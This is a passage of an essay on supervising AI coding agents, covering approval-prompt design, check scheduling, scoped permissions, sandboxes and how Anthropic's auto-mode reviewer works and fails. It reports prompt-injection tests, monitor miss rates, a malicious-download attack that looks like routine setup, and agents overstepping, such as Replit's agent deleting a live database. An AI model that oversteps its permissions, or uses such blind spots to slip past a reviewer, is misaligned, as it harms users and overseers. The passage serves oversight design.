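Lockouts supply the *F* in the inspection condition, but they work only if the check can tell attentive people from inattentive ones. Let *q* be the chance that the check wrongly penalises someone who is paying attention. Attention then costs *q* × *F* on average, so it is the better choice only if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*

Suppose a check catches 30% of lapses and the gain from a lapse is again 50 cents. With no false alarms, a penalty of $1.67 is enough to deter lapses. If the check also penalises attentive drivers 20% of the time, the penalty has to be $5, and an attentive driver loses an average of $1 per check. That gives the driver a good reason to buy a defeat device. Most of the lockouts recorded on video in the Tesla study went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began, so a harsher lockout would have punished many people for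 sensor errors.

With AI agents, a lockout can limit damage as well as penalize inattention. A company could move a developer's agent into a sandbox after the developer misses several seeded commands. The developer would lose some convenience, but the agent could do less damage while the developer was inattentive. Locking a driver out of a car's driver-assistance system is less helpful at first, because the person who then has to drive has just ignored several warnings.

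Shared steering is meant to keep drivers involved without penalties. Partial automation systems that allow it stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while others stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of highway driving, including one of a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line. Owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which allow shared steering, were 40% less likely than owners of General Motors and Tesla systems to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the pickup and trailer. They were 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

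Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers are less willing to step in if they then have to switch the system back on each time. Hands-free driving probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But owners of different brands may differ in other ways, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do. Most owners also believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so any effect of the design on their answers probably came through habit.

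Shared steering is hard to game because it doesn't require the driver to give a separate signal of attention. A comparable design for an agent would let a developer correct a command while the rest of the work continues. If refusing a command stops all the work and approving it takes one keypress, the interface pushes people towards approval.

### Choosing when to ask

An agent that asks after every step wastes the user's time, and one that asks only at the end may have built a lot of work on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the schedule that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, read forward until they found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. In simplified form, the time that a stretch of work adds is

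time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 19% over two steps, 41% over five, and 65% over ten. Longer stretches between checks need fewer confirmations but risk more rework. The model calculates the best places to check by working backwards from the end of the task, and it puts checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85 to 90%. Once the first step is right, the best schedule has checks after the second step, after the third, and at the end.

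Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by almost nothing when it made it halfway through, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the extra checks.

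Frequent checks are worthwhile here because the agents made a mistake in six of every seven tasks. An agent that got 99.9% of steps right would make an error in only 1% of ten-step tasks, and under the same model, very few checks would be worthwhile.

The model also counts only time, so it treats a deleted database like a wrong item in a shopping cart, as something to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. For an action that nobody can undo, the check has to come first, and it is worth making if

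chance of danger × harm × chance that the person notices > cost of the check

Suppose one command in 5,000 would do $10,000 of damage, an average of $2 a command. Thirty seconds of a developer's time costs about 83 cents at $100 an hour. Asking the developer to check each command is worthwhile if they notice 90% of the dangerous ones, which prevents an average of $1.80 of harm per check, but not if they notice only 14%, which prevents 28 cents. Cutting the number of prompts can therefore improve safety if people read the remaining ones much more carefully.

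### Showing what an action would do

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Approving a plan in advance wouldn't necessarily help, since a step like "send the report to the auditor" matches what the user asked for.

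The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests. Twenty people used each way, and every person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
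| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version of the invoice example, the reviewer could see that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement over a plain prompt came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect is less certain. After adjustment, it was about 8 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

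Better prompts take longer to read. At 200 prompts a day, reading the last version would take about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for the short description, so it is practical only for an agent that seldom asks for approval. Reviewers would also probably do worse in real work, where far fewer than half of requests are dangerous.

The statement is only as reliable as the software that writes it. In a separate test, the monitor behind it detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning of the other 11%. When the researchers let the monitor block actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. A monitor that can explain why an action is dangerous may often be able to block it too, so it is less clear what the reviewer adds.

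### Approving a limited range of actions

"Always allow" reduces prompts but usually permits too much. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search a sales folder may also let it search the whole computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as "allow searches in this folder". It records where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. ConLeash then allows later actions within those limits and prompts again for anything beyond them.

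Before a study of ConLeash with 16 people, 13 said they used "always allow" simply to make prompts go away. In the study, participants chose ConLeash's limited "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version in a conventional prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Because its approvals are limited, ConLeash makes choosing "always allow" to avoid prompts less dangerous without requiring people to become more careful.

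The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions. ConLeash detected 95.5% of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved, while auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, stopped only 2.1%. This would be an unfair test of auto mode's safety, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions and many of the 291 were probably harmless. ConLeash also responds to a detection only by asking the user for approval. It would have asked about roughly one action in five, and a user who doesn't read the prompts could still approve them all.

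*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used a simulated day to test setting rules before the agent starts. Participants who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on each action individually, but felt no less in control. They could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", but mostly chose "ask" and then approved many excessive actions themselves.

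The problem is clearest in the rules for private data. No task in the simulated day required private data, so "never" would have blocked every excessive request for it without interfering with any task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know which tasks were coming. ConLeash may have an advantage here because it offers a rule when the user is looking at a real request.

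### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. According to Anthropic, it first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions covered by the user's narrower rules. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually review and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside that folder go to the automated reviewer.

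The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of an agent overstepping. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Like a user who skims prompts, Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for far fewer interruptions, but it made that choice once and measured the result.

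The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. However, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

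In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake human approvers can also make. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research planted attacks in records of real coding work, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models in bypass mode, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer.

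When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is available. This locks out the agent instead of the person, and it leaves the decision to a person when the agent may be at its most dangerous, which seems unwise given how Anthropic's testers did. However, people may read a prompt that appears after hours of silence more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day.

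### Could auto mode make people bolder?

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from May and June 2026, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

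A safeguard that works this well and seldom interrupts may encourage people to give agents more to do. Vorwerck (2026) reports in a company blog post, *Running auto mode in production*, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four sessions running at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others.

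Suppose for a moment that 6.3% and 2.4% were rates of harm per unit of work. Total harm is the rate multiplied by the amount of work, so the work would have to grow by a factor of

6.3 / 2.4 ≈ 2.6

to cancel the improvement. With 25% more work, harm would rise from 2.4 to 3.0, still less than half of 6.3. The extra 0.6 would offset about 15% of the gain of 3.9. But if developers went from one session to four and each did as much work as before, harm would reach 9.6, and auto mode would have backfired. The same could happen without any extra work if people gave the agent much more dangerous tasks.

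This can't be settled from the shares, because they cover only the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged. The figures below are invented, except for the two percentages.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

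Here auto mode has a lower share of harmful sessions but a higher number of them. This could happen if longer sessions give the safety systems more to flag, or if those systems flag dangerous attempts that auto mode then blocks. Auto mode sessions could also be flagged less often, in which case its real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Even a harm rate for all sessions wouldn't account for how much longer auto mode sessions ran.

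The other figures don't measure exposure well either. A ninefold increase in the time between interruptions doesn't mean the agent did nine times as much work, and a count of code changes doesn't show how dangerous they were. Some users seem to limit their own exposure. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Zhou does the same when the agent's work affects other teams. Both appear in Anthropic's marketing, so they may be more careful than most, but they behave as Peltzman's model would predict, accepting less risk where a mistake would do more harm.

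The comparison also depends on what people would have done otherwise. A developer who switches from bypass mode to auto mode gains a safeguard, and may not have been very careful to begin with. But a developer who used to read every prompt could lose protection by switching to auto mode, even without taking on more work.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download program steals whatever data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode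 could prevent this, because the command looks like routine setup.

Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Auto mode partly does this through its "hard denies". Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or passwords to outside services, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is harder to wear down than a prompt, but a model still has to detect that an action would send data outside, and Willison's example is meant to prevent that.

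A sandbox blocks every action outside its boundary, so it doesn't need to recognise which ones are dangerous. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured separately, and says that any task requiring network access weakens the isolation. People can also draw the boundary too widely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work. It also notes that repeated "always allow" clicks only widen a boundary, and that no product it surveyed had a principled way to narrow it again.

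Willison's malicious download is much like `python3 setup.py`, the command in the opening case. A careful developer could read either one and still not know what it would do. In a sandbox that held no customer records and could reach only a few trusted sites, the developer could approve either one without reading it, because there would be very little for the program to steal and nowhere to send it.
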